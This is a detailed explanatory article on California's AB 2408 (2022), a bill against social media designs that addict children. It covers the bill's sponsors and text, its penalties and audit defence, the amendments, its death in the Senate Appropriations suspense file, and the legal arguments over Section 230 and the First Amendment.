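# California's AB 2408, the Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act, and the Children's Advocacy Institute

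## The bill's sponsors, its authors and its final text

Assembly Bill 2408, the Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act, was a 2022 California bill that would have barred large social media platforms from using designs that they knew, or should have known, addict children. Government lawyers could have sought large penalties from companies that broke the rule. The bill never became law because the Senate Appropriations Committee stopped it on 11 August 2022. The committee did so without a public vote, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute's campaign page for the bill, *Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act* (2022).

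### Sponsors and authors

In California, a bill's authors are the legislators who introduce it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it. AB 2408 had two authors and two sponsors.

The Children's Advocacy Institute (CAI) is an academic and advocacy centre at the University of San Diego School of Law. Robert Fellmeth, a law professor at the school, founded it in 1989 and was still its executive director in 2022. He began as one of "Nader's Raiders", the young investigators whom the consumer advocate Ralph Nader organised in the late 1960s, and later worked as a prosecutor. Most of the achievements listed in CAI's *History and Purpose* concern foster care and child protection. They include a lawsuit over low payments to foster parents, another over the caseloads of lawyers for abused children, and a law opening official records when a child dies of abuse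 or neglect. App design was closer to Fellmeth's earlier work in consumer protection than to these subjects, and the final bill would have relied on consumer-protection law for its enforcement.

Ed Howard, CAI's senior counsel, spoke in support of the bill when it was introduced. He told the Paso Robles Daily News, in *Social media liability bill introduced in state legislature*, that the state should not need a law telling very profitable companies not to addict children. "But here we are," he added. Fellmeth has since retired, which his colleagues marked in February 2025, and Jessica Heldman now runs CAI.

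Common Sense Media, the co-sponsor, is a nonprofit best known for rating films, games and apps for parents. Jim Steyer, its founder and chief executive, thought the big technology companies would not change their practices unless somebody made them.

The bill's authors were Jordan Cunningham, a Republican from San Luis Obispo County, and Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland. Cunningham had four children, three of them teenagers. In the Los Angeles Times' *California bill would let parents sue social media companies for addicting kids* (March 2022), he said friends had told him that using TikTok or Instagram had brought on depression or, in some cases, anorexia in their children. He said a "catalyst" for the bill was the internal Facebook research that a former employee had leaked the previous autumn. In the same session, Wicks also carried AB 2273, a bill on the design of online services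 that children are likely to use.

### Negligence, enforcement and Section 230

Three pieces of existing law shaped the text. One is the duty of ordinary care in section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. This duty is the basis of negligence claims. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful person would have, and caused an injury as a result. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended the harm or even knew of it. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist without seeing them may still be liable, because a careful driver would have looked.

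Injured people usually sue for themselves and keep what they win as compensation, under what lawyers call a private right of action. Some laws leave enforcement wholly or partly to public prosecutors, who in this setting bring civil, not criminal, cases. Prosecutors can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, and for civil penalties, which go to the state or a local government. California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, is enforced largely through such cases.

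The third piece is a federal law, Section 230, enacted in 1996, which provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2408 (Cunningham)* (2022), a staff analysis of the bill, traces the provision to two trial-court rulings of the early 1990s, which suggested that a service that moderated its users' posts at all might be liable for the defamatory ones. Congress removed that risk and separately protected services that take down offensive material in good faith. No state may impose liability inconsistent with Section 230, so California cannot make platforms liable for what their users post.

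A law about what the platform itself builds has a better chance, and the bill's supporters relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* to argue this. Snapchat, a photo-messaging app, had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a picture or video. Some young people opened it shortly before they died in a high-speed crash, and their parents sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, reversed the dismissal. It held that Section 230 applies only where a claim treats the service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information, and that the parents' claim was about Snap's own product. AB 2408 likewise based liability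 on a platform's designs rather than on its users' posts.

### What the bill prohibited

The final text is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2408* (2022), as amended on 30 June. Earlier versions relied on the negligence statute and would have let parents sue. The final version would have added section 17052 to the Business and Professions Code.

The bill's central sentence barred platforms from using any "design, feature, or affordance" that they knew, or with reasonable care should have known, "causes child users to become addicted to the platform". An affordance is something a product lets or encourages a person to do, such as tapping a heart under a photograph. The bill did not define these three terms or list banned features. Common Sense Media had its own list of features it suspected of being addictive, which included autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications, posts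 that vanish after a short time and "beautifying" filters.

The word "algorithm" does not appear in the text, but the phrase is broad enough to cover algorithms, including the recommendation feeds on most large platforms. In these feeds, software trained on users' past behaviour picks what each person sees next. People close to the bill read the phrase that way. Cunningham told the Los Angeles Times that companies could comply by disabling whatever features "within their algorithms" were creating the addictions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee counted Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the photos and videos, among the features "at the heart of the bill".

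AB 2408 prohibited negligently addicting children as well as doing so deliberately, because it covered companies that "should have known" of the effect. A company that had never studied whether its notifications addicted teenagers could have broken the law if a reasonably careful company would have found out. Only the largest penalty, discussed below, required knowing and willful conduct. Both supporters and critics tended to describe the bill more narrowly, as a measure against deliberate addiction, which may be a fair account of its motive. Cunningham said that some companies "intentionally design features" with this effect. Goldman (2022), in *Is the California Legislature Addicted to Performative Election-Year Stunts*, a law professor's hostile reading of the final text, likewise read the bill as based on the assumption that platforms were addicting children on purpose.

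### Addiction, children and platforms

The bill's definition of addiction had two requirements. The user had to show preoccupation or obsession with a platform, withdrawal, or difficulty in stopping or cutting down despite wanting to. The use also had to cause harm, which could be "physical, mental, emotional, developmental, or material". A fifteen-year-old who tried every week to spend less time on an app and failed would meet the definition if they lost sleep as a result, but not if they came to no harm.

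A child who spends five hours a day on an app and doesn't want to stop is probably outside the bill's definition of addiction. But the grammar could be read so that the wish to stop qualifies only the difficulty in stopping, in which case preoccupation and harm would be enough. The bill required no clinical diagnosis and set no minimum for how long the problem had lasted or how severe the harm was. The text also mistakenly defines "addicted" as "to knowingly or negligently cause addiction", which makes the central sentence nonsensical when substituted into it. An earlier version had defined the verb "addict" in those words, and the definition seems to have been kept when the term changed. The wording does confirm that the drafters had negligence in mind.

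The bill defined a child user as anyone under 18 who used a social media platform. The federal children's privacy law covers only children under 13. Goldman pointed out that the bill did not specify when a platform counts as knowing that a user is a child.

The bill defined a social media platform as a service that had users in California and a "substantial function" of connecting people so that they could interact socially. The service also had to let users set up a profile, build a list of people they were connected to, and post material that others could see. Offering email or direct messages was not enough by itself, and the definition excluded workplace tools restricted to a company's own staff. Goldman assumed that the definition otherwise covered every service built on user-generated content.

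The bill exempted two other kinds of platform. The first was any platform whose controlling company had gross revenue of less than $100 million in the previous calendar year. A small app belonging to a large corporation would therefore have been covered, while an independent app with just as many teenage users might have been exempt. The second was any platform whose primary function was playing video games. Goldman thought this odd, since people have for decades accused video games of addicting children. The Senate committee's staff doubted that any service would meet the new definition of a social media platform and still be primarily for games, but Cunningham wanted to keep the exemption.

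### Who could sue, and for how much

Only public prosecutors could bring a case, and they had to be the Attorney General, a district attorney, a county counsel or a city attorney authorized under section 17204, the existing list of who may enforce the Unfair Competition Law. City attorneys generally qualify only in cities of more than 750,000 people, so Los Angeles could have sued but most towns could not. Parents and children had no right to sue under the bill.

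A prosecutor who won could have collected the ordinary civil penalty under section 17206, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 461* (2021) had last amended. In 2022 that penalty was at most $2,500 per violation, and it would have applied to negligent violations as well as deliberate ones. AB 2408 also allowed an additional penalty of up to $250,000 for each "knowing and willful" violation, and provided for litigation costs and attorneys' fees. None of the penalty money would have gone to the children. In a case brought by the Attorney General, half goes to the county where the court sits and half to the state, for use in enforcing consumer-protection laws.

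If a court found that one platform's recommendation feed had addicted 10,000 children in California, and counted each child as one violation, the ordinary penalty could reach $25 million (10,000 × $2,500). If the court also found that the company had acted knowingly and willfully, the additional penalty could reach $2.5 billion (10,000 × $250,000). Both figures are maximums. Under section 17206, a judge sets the amount after considering factors such as the seriousness, duration and willfulness of the misconduct and the defendant's net worth.

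The step of counting each child as one violation is an assumption, because the bill did not define how to count. The Unfair Competition Law does not either. Courts settle the question case by case, as the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) confirmed. The wording of AB 2408 leaves room for very different answers. What it forbids is the use of a design, so a company might argue that one feed is one violation however many children it addicts. A court might also count days, as one did for misleading statements on a retailer's website. For the same imaginary platform, over one year, the ceilings would be:

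| What counts as one violation | Number | Ordinary penalty | Additional penalty, if knowing and willful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each addicted child | 10,000 | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| Each day the feed runs | 365 | $912,500 | $91.25 million |
| Each offending feature | 1 | $2,500 | $250,000 |

Past cases suggest how a court might have counted violations, though they concern false advertising and it is uncertain how they would apply to product design. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), prosecutors wanted to count violations by the circulation of the newspapers that had printed a misleading advertisement. The court refused because the circulation of a single newspaper could have produced a penalty of over $2.5 billion, which would have violated due process. *Brief in Opposition*, which Bonta, Mongan and colleagues (2023) filed in the US Supreme Court for California, describes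 a later case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted each deceptive communication separately and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. The appeal court struck out about $42 million for lack of evidence about what sales staff had said aloud, but upheld the rest, more than $300 million. The ordinary $2,500 penalty alone could therefore have produced a total in the hundreds of millions, if there were enough violations and a court counted them individually. A penalty in the billions, as in the top row of the table, would have faced the due process objection that succeeded in *Olson*.

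### The audit defence

A platform could avoid these penalties if it proved that it audited its practices and features at least quarterly for any with the potential to "cause or contribute to" the addiction of children. It also had to prove that, within 30 days of completing an audit, it corrected anything that posed "more than a de minimis risk" of a violation, meaning more than a trivial one. This threshold was low enough that a platform might have had to change a feature that probably addicted nobody.

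The bill set no qualifications for auditors and did not require them to be independent. Goldman concluded that a company could in theory audit itself, and expected that in practice platforms would look for permissive auditors. He also thought 30 days was too short to fix or remove many features, so companies would get the auditor's approval for each change before launch and every quarterly report would show no problems. His prediction is plausible, though a prosecutor could still have argued that a sham audit did not qualify as a programme "to detect" anything.

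A successful audit defence would have barred only civil penalties under section 17052 or section 17206. The Senate committee's staff described it more broadly, as a defence "to any actions". The Children's Advocacy Institute's fact sheet, *AB 2408 (Cunningham and Wicks)*, was more accurate in promising a safe harbour from "some penalties". Under the Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors can also obtain injunctions and restitution, as the California Supreme Court's *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Alameda County* (2020) sets out, and the audit defence affected neither. Restitution, the return of money lost, would mean little to children who use a free service. An injunction could matter a lot, because a judge could have ordered even a platform with a perfect audit record to switch off autoplay for minors. If the company intentionally disobeyed, it would have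 faced a separate penalty under section 17207 of up to $6,000 for each day the violation continued, which the audit defence did not cover. Goldman also lists criminal sanctions among the remaining remedies, though section 17052 itself provides for none.

### The carve-outs

The bill exempted platforms from liability for content that users post, for "passively displaying" content created entirely by third parties, and for information that the platform had no part in creating or developing. It also excluded any conduct that Section 230, the First Amendment or the free-speech clause of the California constitution protects.

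Infinite scroll and late-night notifications fall fairly clearly outside the exclusions for content, since their pull does not depend on any particular post. A recommendation feed is harder to classify. It is a design feature, and a company that ranks and selects posts for each child is arguably doing more than passively displaying them, but other users may have made everything in the feed. The bill had no rule for separating design from content. It excluded whatever Section 230 and the constitutions protect, which left the question to the courts.

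Two remaining clauses dealt with lawsuits brought under existing law. The first would preserve any claim a person already had against a platform, so a family could still sue for ordinary negligence. The second would bar anyone in such a suit from using AB 2408's legislative history as evidence of what the legislature intended. Without the second clause, a platform might have argued that lawmakers had considered letting parents sue and had decided against it.

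## How the bill was amended and then held in committee

Cunningham and Wicks introduced AB 2408 on 17 February 2022 and announced it on 15 March, when the Los Angeles Times reported that it would let parents of addicted children claim damages. The bill still gave parents the right to sue when the full Assembly passed it in May. Cunningham dropped that provision in late June to answer objections in the Senate, but the bill died in committee six weeks later.

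### The votes

No one cast a recorded vote against the bill. Plural Policy's *AB 2408* (2022), a log of the official actions, records votes of 9 to 0 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 3 May, 51 to 0 on the Assembly floor on 23 May, and 8 to 0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee on 28 June.

Support was less solid than those numbers suggest. The Assembly has 80 seats, and 29 recorded no vote. A bill needs 41 ayes to pass there, however few the noes, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. Some of the 29 may have been absent, but Symon (2022), in *Bill To Punish Social Media Companies For Addictive Features For Minor Users*, found members of both parties choosing not to vote rather than vote no. In a CalMatters commentary, *California can end social media’s immoral ploys to keep children clicking* (2022), State Senator Henry Stern and Common Sense Media's Jim Steyer, who both supported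 the bill, named Robert Hertzberg as the only Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee who had not voted aye.

### From March to June

The version of 24 March was the harshest on platforms. It would have created a duty not to addict children and let anyone with authority to assert an injured child's legal rights, normally a parent, sue over a breach. Once a family had proved that a platform addicted their child, the company would have had to prove which of the child's injuries, such as an eating disorder, it had not caused or made worse. The amendments of 4 May removed that burden of proof, as the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB2408* (2022) shows. They also dropped a requirement that a platform start its audits before the offending practice began, which made the audit defence easier to use.

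The Assembly passed the 4 May text. Two more rounds of amendments followed in the Senate, on 20 and 30 June:

| | 4 May | 20 June | 30 June (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Parents or others acting for an injured child | Children, parents and public prosecutors | Public prosecutors only |
| Where the duty sat | A new section 1714.48 of the Civil Code | Section 1714 itself, the general negligence law | A new section 17052 of the Business and Professions Code |
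| Damages | Actual and punitive damages, with at least $1,000 per member of a class action | Negligence damages, with at least $1,000 per member of a class action | None |
| Civil penalties per violation | Up to $25,000, plus up to $250,000 if knowing or willful | The same amounts, for prosecutors only, with the larger one if knowing and willful | Up to $2,500 under existing law, plus up to $250,000 if knowing and willful |
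| Features from before 2023 | Liability, unless the platform dropped them by 1 April 2023 | Liability, unless the platform dropped them by a date left blank | No liability |
| Children's personal data | No addicting children through its use or sale | No such clause | No such clause |

A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint, so the $1,000 minimum could have added up quickly.

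The early text barred platforms from addicting children by using or selling their personal data. A company that sold data without addicting anyone would not have broken the rule. Some descriptions of the clause were broader. Symon, for example, wrote that the bill would prohibit the use and sale of a child's personal data. The clause was removed on 20 June, leaving design as the only basis for liability.

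The same amendments made negligence harder to prove. Previously, a platform could have been liable for merely contributing to an addiction. According to the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB2408 Compare Versions* (2022), a family suing under the 20 June text would have had to prove that a feature was a "substantial factor" in the child's addiction and harm, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen both. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested the stricter causation standard.

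Moving the duty into section 1714 fit the authors' legal theory that ordinary care already required platforms not to addict children. They told the committee that the bill would only state the obvious, and that waiting for a court to do so might take a decade. Appeals are slow, and a rich company could pay a family to settle before any court published a ruling.

### Why parents lost the right to sue

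The committee's staff present the final rewrite as a response to the bill's opponents. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and Snap, had complained of "immense liability" and warned that one class action "could easily approach half a billion dollars". The coalition's letter listed the $25,000 and $250,000 penalties among the sums a parent might win, although the 20 June amendments had already reserved those for prosecutors. Even without the penalties, a class action on behalf of 500,000 children, at $1,000 each, would have reached half a billion dollars.

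In *Capitol bracing for social media showdown*, Hoeven (2022) attributed the change to "ardent opposition from the tech industry" and to concerns in both parties. Cunningham told her that Republicans were generally "kind of allergic to lawsuits" and that many Democrats were enamoured of the big technology companies. Removing the private suits at least addressed the Republicans' objection.

Liability for past conduct was removed at the same time. It was meant as an incentive for platforms to get rid of harmful features by the deadline, since a platform that didn't would have had to pay for the harm those features had already done, including suicides and eating disorders. The committee's staff give no separate reason for removing it. It had obviously added to the liability that opponents were complaining about. It also concerned damages owed to children, so it would have had little effect once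 nobody could claim damages under the bill.

A platform could have cited either deletion against families who were already suing under section 1714. According to the committee's staff, the clause on legislative history was meant to guard against this. The clause failed with the bill, but courts usually give little weight to what a legislature failed to pass, so losing the clause probably did the families little harm.

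The rewrite cut the maximum penalty for a negligent violation by 90%. For the hypothetical platform that addicted 10,000 children, the maximum fell from $250 million to $25 million, at one violation per child. The rewrite also made the audit defence far more useful to platforms. Under the earlier versions, a platform with a perfect audit record was safe from civil penalties, but parents could still have sued it for damages under the bill.

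Cunningham denied that the changes had weakened the bill. He told Hoeven that if prosecutors won, the court would issue a statewide injunction "barring any company" from using the feature in question. An injunction could have mattered more to a platform than a fine, but it ordinarily binds the company that lost the case, not its competitors. The 4 May text had also let parents ask for injunctions, so the rewrite didn't add this power. It did take away families' chance of compensation under the bill and their ability to sue under it when no prosecutor wanted to.

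The new version may have won over at least one opponent. In June the committee listed Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that campaigns against surveillance, as an opponent, but the Children's Advocacy Institute's campaign page lists it as a supporter. The page also lists the California Federation of Teachers and the chair of the Orange County Republican Party as supporters. Stern and Steyer invited veteran observers of state politics to name another bill backed by both a large teachers' union and that county's Republican chair.

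### The summer's lobbying

TechNet remained opposed to the bill. Dylan Hoffman, its executive director for California, told Hoeven in July that the group planned "to pursue every legislative avenue to try to stop the bill" and that no amendment could improve it. Governing's *California Can No Longer Sue Social Media for Addicting Kids*, a reprinted Sacramento Bee story, attributes the promise to Meta's lobbying firm, but Hoffman was speaking for TechNet, and Meta is one of its many members. Symon wrote, without citing a source, that Meta, Twitter, Snap and TikTok spent millions on lobbying.

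NetChoice, another technology trade association, wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 2 August. The letter, *AB 2408 Undermines Parental Choice, Fails Children and Teens* (Huddleston, 2022), listed three grounds for opposing the bill: parental choice, young people's access to useful technology, and the constitution. None concerned the bill's cost to the state, which is what an appropriations committee exists to consider.

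That same day the committee placed AB 2408 on its suspense file. The appropriations committee in each house of the Legislature sets its costlier bills aside and decides on them in a batch, twice a year. Sheeler, Holden and Hobbs (2022), in *California Lawmakers Use Secretive Process To Kill Would-Be Laws*, give the threshold as $50,000 from the state's general fund or $150,000 from a special fund. At the suspense hearing the committee takes no testimony. It releases some bills to the floor, often with amendments, and holds the rest, which kills them for the year. Defenders call the procedure an efficient way to screen hundreds of bills for cost, while critics say it lets lawmakers get rid of an awkward bill without voting on it.

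Two days later, on 4 August, a "Technology Policy Summit" opened at the Carneros Resort and Spa in the Napa Valley. The host was the Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy, a nonprofit affiliated with the Legislature's technology caucus. Assemblymember Evan Low led the caucus, and his chief of staff sat on the foundation's board. The Los Angeles Times' *Why are lawmakers luring tech lobbyists to wine country*, a July commentary based on a copy of the invitation, lists the prices. A $10,000 donation bought attendance for the two days, and $20,000 bought a place on a panel. For $35,000, a company could choose a topic to brief lawmakers on and pick the moderator. The law did not require the foundation to name its donors, but Low had reported that Facebook was among those who gave at his request the year before.

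Anthony Portantino, the Democratic senator who chaired the Appropriations Committee, attended the Napa conference. His office confirmed this to Hoeven (2022), in *Lawmakers, lobbyists gather in Napa ahead of key votes*, and said that going to a conference did not affect his decisions. His spokesperson said that, for the senator, listening to a panel was "no different than tuning into a podcast". TechNet's member companies were invited, but Hoffman would not say whether they planned to go. The topics Hoeven listed from a draft agenda included cryptocurrency, facial recognition and remote work, but not children's use of social media. An agenda would not show what attendees discussed informally, such as over dinner.

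### 11 August

The Senate committee went through 491 bills on 11 August in about two hours and forty minutes, or roughly 20 seconds a bill. Portantino opened by defending the procedure, saying that senators would only vote because every bill had already had a public hearing. Sheeler and colleagues describe the meeting as almost impossible to follow, with Portantino whispering to other Democrats and several times calling the majority leader out of the room to talk in private. The committee did not discuss the bills it killed. The official entry for AB 2408 reads "Held under submission" and lists no vote.

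The full Senate never voted on the bill in any form, though some coverage that week is misleading on this point. Symon wrote that "a quick vote" had killed the bill, and also described the superseded version that let parents sue.

Cost is the only official ground for putting a bill on the suspense file, and the committee's staff estimated that this bill would require five new positions at the state Department of Justice and give the courts more work. Cunningham did not believe the estimate. "I don't know where they got that information from," he told Sheeler and colleagues, adding that to his knowledge the Attorney General had never asked for more staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who runs the department, had sent a letter supporting the bill on 5 August, six days before the hearing. Cunningham said that he and Bonta's office were still working on some fairly minor amendments that month.

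Cunningham also wondered how the bill had reached Senate Appropriations, since it had never gone through Assembly Appropriations. The California Legislature's digest of the 4 May text lists the bill as not needing a fiscal committee. The Senate assigned AB 2408 to Appropriations as well as Judiciary on 1 June, before either of that month's rewrites. The fiscal committee label changed on 20 June, when public prosecutors first appeared in the bill, which would fit a cost estimate based on government lawyers' time. The switch to prosecutors cannot be why the bill was sent to Appropriations, because the Senate had already assigned it there.

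If the estimate was sound, five salaries would have exceeded either threshold, and the bill belonged on the suspense file. This does not explain why the committee kept it there. The two appropriations committees released 612 of the 814 bills they decided that day, or about three in four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media addiction bill fails in California Legislature*.

In a statement to dot.LA, a news site that covers Los Angeles technology companies, Cunningham said that Portantino, the committee's chair, had "made the unilateral decision" to stop the bill. Cunningham gave no reason for the decision and no evidence that Portantino had acted alone. Portantino's office did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Cunningham said elsewhere that a bill's fate in Appropriations sometimes depends on whether the chair likes it, but also that he would never know why the senators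 had held this one.

Cunningham also connected the outcome to Napa. He said voters would have backed the idea overwhelmingly because it would cost the companies too much "to take every California voter on a Tech Caucus junket in Napa". The link between the summit and the bill's death is his inference. The timing and Portantino's attendance make the suspicion understandable, but nobody has produced evidence of what, if anything, lobbyists said to Portantino there about AB 2408. The committee let Wicks's companion bill, AB 2273, through from the same suspense file, although the industry was lobbying against it too.

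In the headline on its campaign page, CAI blamed the State Senate as a whole. Steyer singled out Portantino, who he said in Common Sense Media's *Statement on California's Social Media Liability Bill Failure to Pass* (2022) had shown that children's safety was "not a top priority". On behalf of TechNet, Hoffman welcomed the result, saying the bill would have punished companies "for simply having a platform that kids can access" and driven them to stop serving children.

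Cunningham could not bring the bill back himself because he was not running for re-election. "This one smarts," he said. CAI was soon campaigning for a new platform liability bill for 2023.

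## The arguments for and against the bill

The written arguments for and against AB 2408 address several versions of the bill, and some objections concern provisions that Cunningham removed on 30 June. The sponsors' case hardly changed that summer, although the June rewrite weakened parts of it.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors believed that platforms already owed their users ordinary care. In their CalMatters commentary, Stern and Steyer compared a duty not to addict children with everyday precautions such as caution signs on slippery floors. The legislators who introduced the bill added that companies owe children more care than adults. They relied on an old California case involving a mining company, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quote. Under that case, anyone who puts something attractive but dangerous where children gather must take care that it doesn't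 injure them, because children usually can't recognise the danger. In the Los Angeles Times, Cunningham gave the example that nobody may sell a stuffed toy for a five-year-old's bed with toxic chemicals in it.

Goldman objected that American law very rarely makes companies liable for addicting their customers. He wrote that cigarette makers, brewers and casinos aren't liable for their customers' addictions. Section 1714, the negligence statute the sponsors relied on, partly supports both sides. It treats drinking alcohol, not serving it, as the legal cause of injuries a drunk person inflicts. But it also allows claims against an adult who knowingly serves alcohol at home to someone under 21, so lawmakers had already made an exception for the young. Opioid manufacturers had also just agreed to pay San Francisco $54 million, according to a headline in the newsletter where Hoeven covered AB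 2408. Opioid cases are only a partial precedent for the bill, because they depended largely on how companies marketed and distributed the drugs.

Supporters of the bill did not want to wait for a court to settle the question, because that would take a long time and companies might pay families to drop their cases. To show that companies could afford this, they cited one that could pay a $5 billion federal fine and see its shares rise the next day. Goldman, by contrast, advised the state in *A Short Explainer of Why California's Social Media Addiction Bill (AB 2408)* (2022) to see how the lawsuits already under way turned out before spending public money defending a law against the same challenges.

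The June rewrite undercut the argument that the bill would be faster than waiting for the courts. The earlier version put the duty in section 1714, which would have established that ordinary care includes not addicting children. The final text created a separate rule for prosecutors but did not settle whether addicting children is negligent, so families suing for themselves would still have had to wait for a ruling.

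The sponsors also made an economic argument. According to the findings at the start of the California Legislature's final text, platforms earn nearly all their revenue from advertising and can show more advertisements the longer people stay. The drafters added that addicted users are especially profitable, and that teenagers are especially vulnerable because the brain's reward system develops well before self-control does. This gives platforms a motive, but it doesn't prove that any particular feature addicts anyone, and other businesses have the same motive. Magid (2022), in *Pair of California Bills to Protect Kids Online Show Promise*, compared such features with the cliffhangers that keep television viewers up past their bedtime. Magid disclosed that ConnectSafely, the online-safety nonprofit he runs, receives money from Meta and Google.

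The penalties were also meant to shift the cost of addiction from families to companies. The Children's Advocacy Institute wrote in its fact sheet that everyone except the very profitable companies that caused the harm was paying for it, through therapy bills, hospital bills and missed work. The final bill no longer provided for damages, so it could have saved families money only by preventing addiction.

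### The leaked Facebook research

The sponsors' best-known evidence came from inside Facebook, now called Meta, which owns Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and testified to Congress about them. The bill's findings, the committee's analysis and CAI's campaign material all quote figures from the leak. The figures come from different groups of people and measure different things:

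| Figure | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6% | 14-year-olds | Having no control over their use, and material harm from it to their health or schoolwork |
| 32% | Teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies | Instagram made them feel worse |
| 13% in Britain, 6% in the US | Teenage users who had suicidal thoughts | They traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram |
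| 66% of girls, 40% of boys | Teenagers on Instagram | Comparing themselves unfavourably with others |
| 1 in 8 | Facebook users | Compulsive use that interfered with sleep, work or relationships |

Only the first and last rows concern anything like addiction. The 32% figure is the most famous, and it is easy to misread. One internal slide shortened a similar finding to "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", although the research concerned girls who already had such issues. The figure is also weak support for the bill, because girls who felt worse after looking at other people's photographs were reacting mainly to content, and the final text exempted platforms from liability for content that users post.

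The 5 to 6% figure is much closer to the bill's subject. Facebook called the pattern "problematic use", and its two survey questions, about control and harm, roughly match the two halves of the bill's definition of addiction. Haugen thought that Facebook's standard was very high and that the survey counted only children with "the self-awareness to admit" both problems. The bill's definition covered several other signs of addiction and any emotional harm, so more children might have met it.

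The drafters applied the figure to all of Instagram's child users, though it covered only 14-year-olds, and concluded that the problem affected "millions of children". About 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, according to the Wall Street Journal. If the 5 to 6% rate for 14-year-olds held at every age, the problem would affect between 1.1 and 1.3 million of them. The total might reach several million worldwide, but the findings don't show the calculation. In their CalMatters piece, Stern and Steyer gave a higher range for 14-year-olds, 5.8 to 8%, without explaining the difference.

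All these figures are self-reported. Some teenagers may hide a problem or fail to notice it, while others may blame an app for distress that began elsewhere. None of the figures comes from a comparison of similar teenagers with and without Instagram, or with and without a particular feature, so they can't show how much of the harm a design caused. They do show that a platform can ask its users about loss of control and harm, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it had no way to know.

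Goldman pointed out that the leaked slide that reported harm to the self-image of 20% of teenage girls also reported a benefit to 40%. CAI's campaign page quotes a similar figure for harm, one in five teenagers, but not the figure for benefit. When asked about the bill, Meta pointed to its earlier rebuttals of Haugen's description of the research.

The committee's staff also cited research from outside the leak. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers altered what almost 700,000 Facebook users saw in their feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negative ones. This is evidence that changing a feed can affect behaviour, and perhaps mood, but the researchers didn't measure addiction. A 2018 review by Zaheer Hussain and Mark Griffiths found that problematic use tends to go with symptoms such as depression and anxiety, particularly in adolescents. This could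 be because heavy use makes teenagers depressed or because depressed teenagers use social media more.

Magid doubted that "addiction" was the right word. He noted that the official bodies for psychiatrists and psychologists did not classify social media as addictive, though they accepted that obsessive use could be harmful. The bill avoided some of this dispute by including its own definition of addiction.

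### Can the law separate design from content?

The sponsors found a way around Section 230 in *Lemmon v. Snap*, the lawsuit over Snapchat's speed filter. The Ninth Circuit followed *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) and asked whether the parents' claim treated Snap as a publisher or speaker.

Publishing here generally means reviewing and editing other people's material and deciding whether to carry it. The parents' claim rested instead on manufacturers' duty to design reasonably safe products. Such a claim depends on whether the harm a company could reasonably foresee outweighs the product's usefulness. Snap could have removed its speed filter without changing anything users had posted. The parents also complained about Snapchat's "trophies" and "streaks", which rewarded people for using the app without telling them how to earn the rewards. This complaint is closer to AB 2408 than the one about the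 filter, because the rewards were there to keep people engaged.

Still, the judges only allowed the lawsuit to proceed and did not decide whether Snap had been negligent. The alleged danger, a car crash, also didn't depend on how appealing other users' posts were.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, thought this difference was fatal to the bill. When a platform tells a teenager that Alice has left a comment, it is delivering something Alice wrote. Recommending a group likewise helps the teenager find other people's speech. EFF argued that the bill would relabel these services as "engagement" and punish platforms for providing them.

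The final text banned notifications and recommendations only where they addicted children. A court could perhaps have separated the content of a notification, such as the news that Alice had commented, from the decision to send twenty alerts during the night. Making that separation for recommendations would have been harder. Goldman doubted that any addiction could be separated from the posts people were consuming. If he was right, the clause excluding everything that Section 230 protects would have left almost nothing of the bill; otherwise, it would have removed little.

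A law that Section 230 does not preempt must still satisfy the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces an easier test, but still can't burden much more speech than its purpose requires. The committee's staff thought AB 2408 was arguably neutral because it did not depend on what people posted. They again drew on *Lemmon*, although that decision concerned Section 230.

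Huddleston, writing for NetChoice, replied that the First Amendment also protects distributing speech by algorithm. TechNet's Dylan Hoffman likewise compared the bill with attempts by Texas and Florida to regulate online speech. A coalition that included Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, added that children have their own rights to receive information and express themselves. The bill excluded conduct that the First Amendment protects, which partly answers these objections. But a company would have had to go to court to learn which features the exclusion covered, and might have dropped a lawful feature to avoid the risk.

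Huddleston and Goldman also raised the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade across their borders. The bill's final text gave this objection some support, because it required a platform to have users in California but did not say that the addicted children had to live there. A court would probably have read that limit into the bill, since California judges generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state.

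### Liability and the exclusion of minors

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet complained that the bill created enormous liability for violations it did not clearly define. Much of this objection, including the warning about a half-billion-dollar class action, no longer applied after the 30 June rewrite removed private suits. The complaint about clarity still applied, because the final text did not specify how to count violations.

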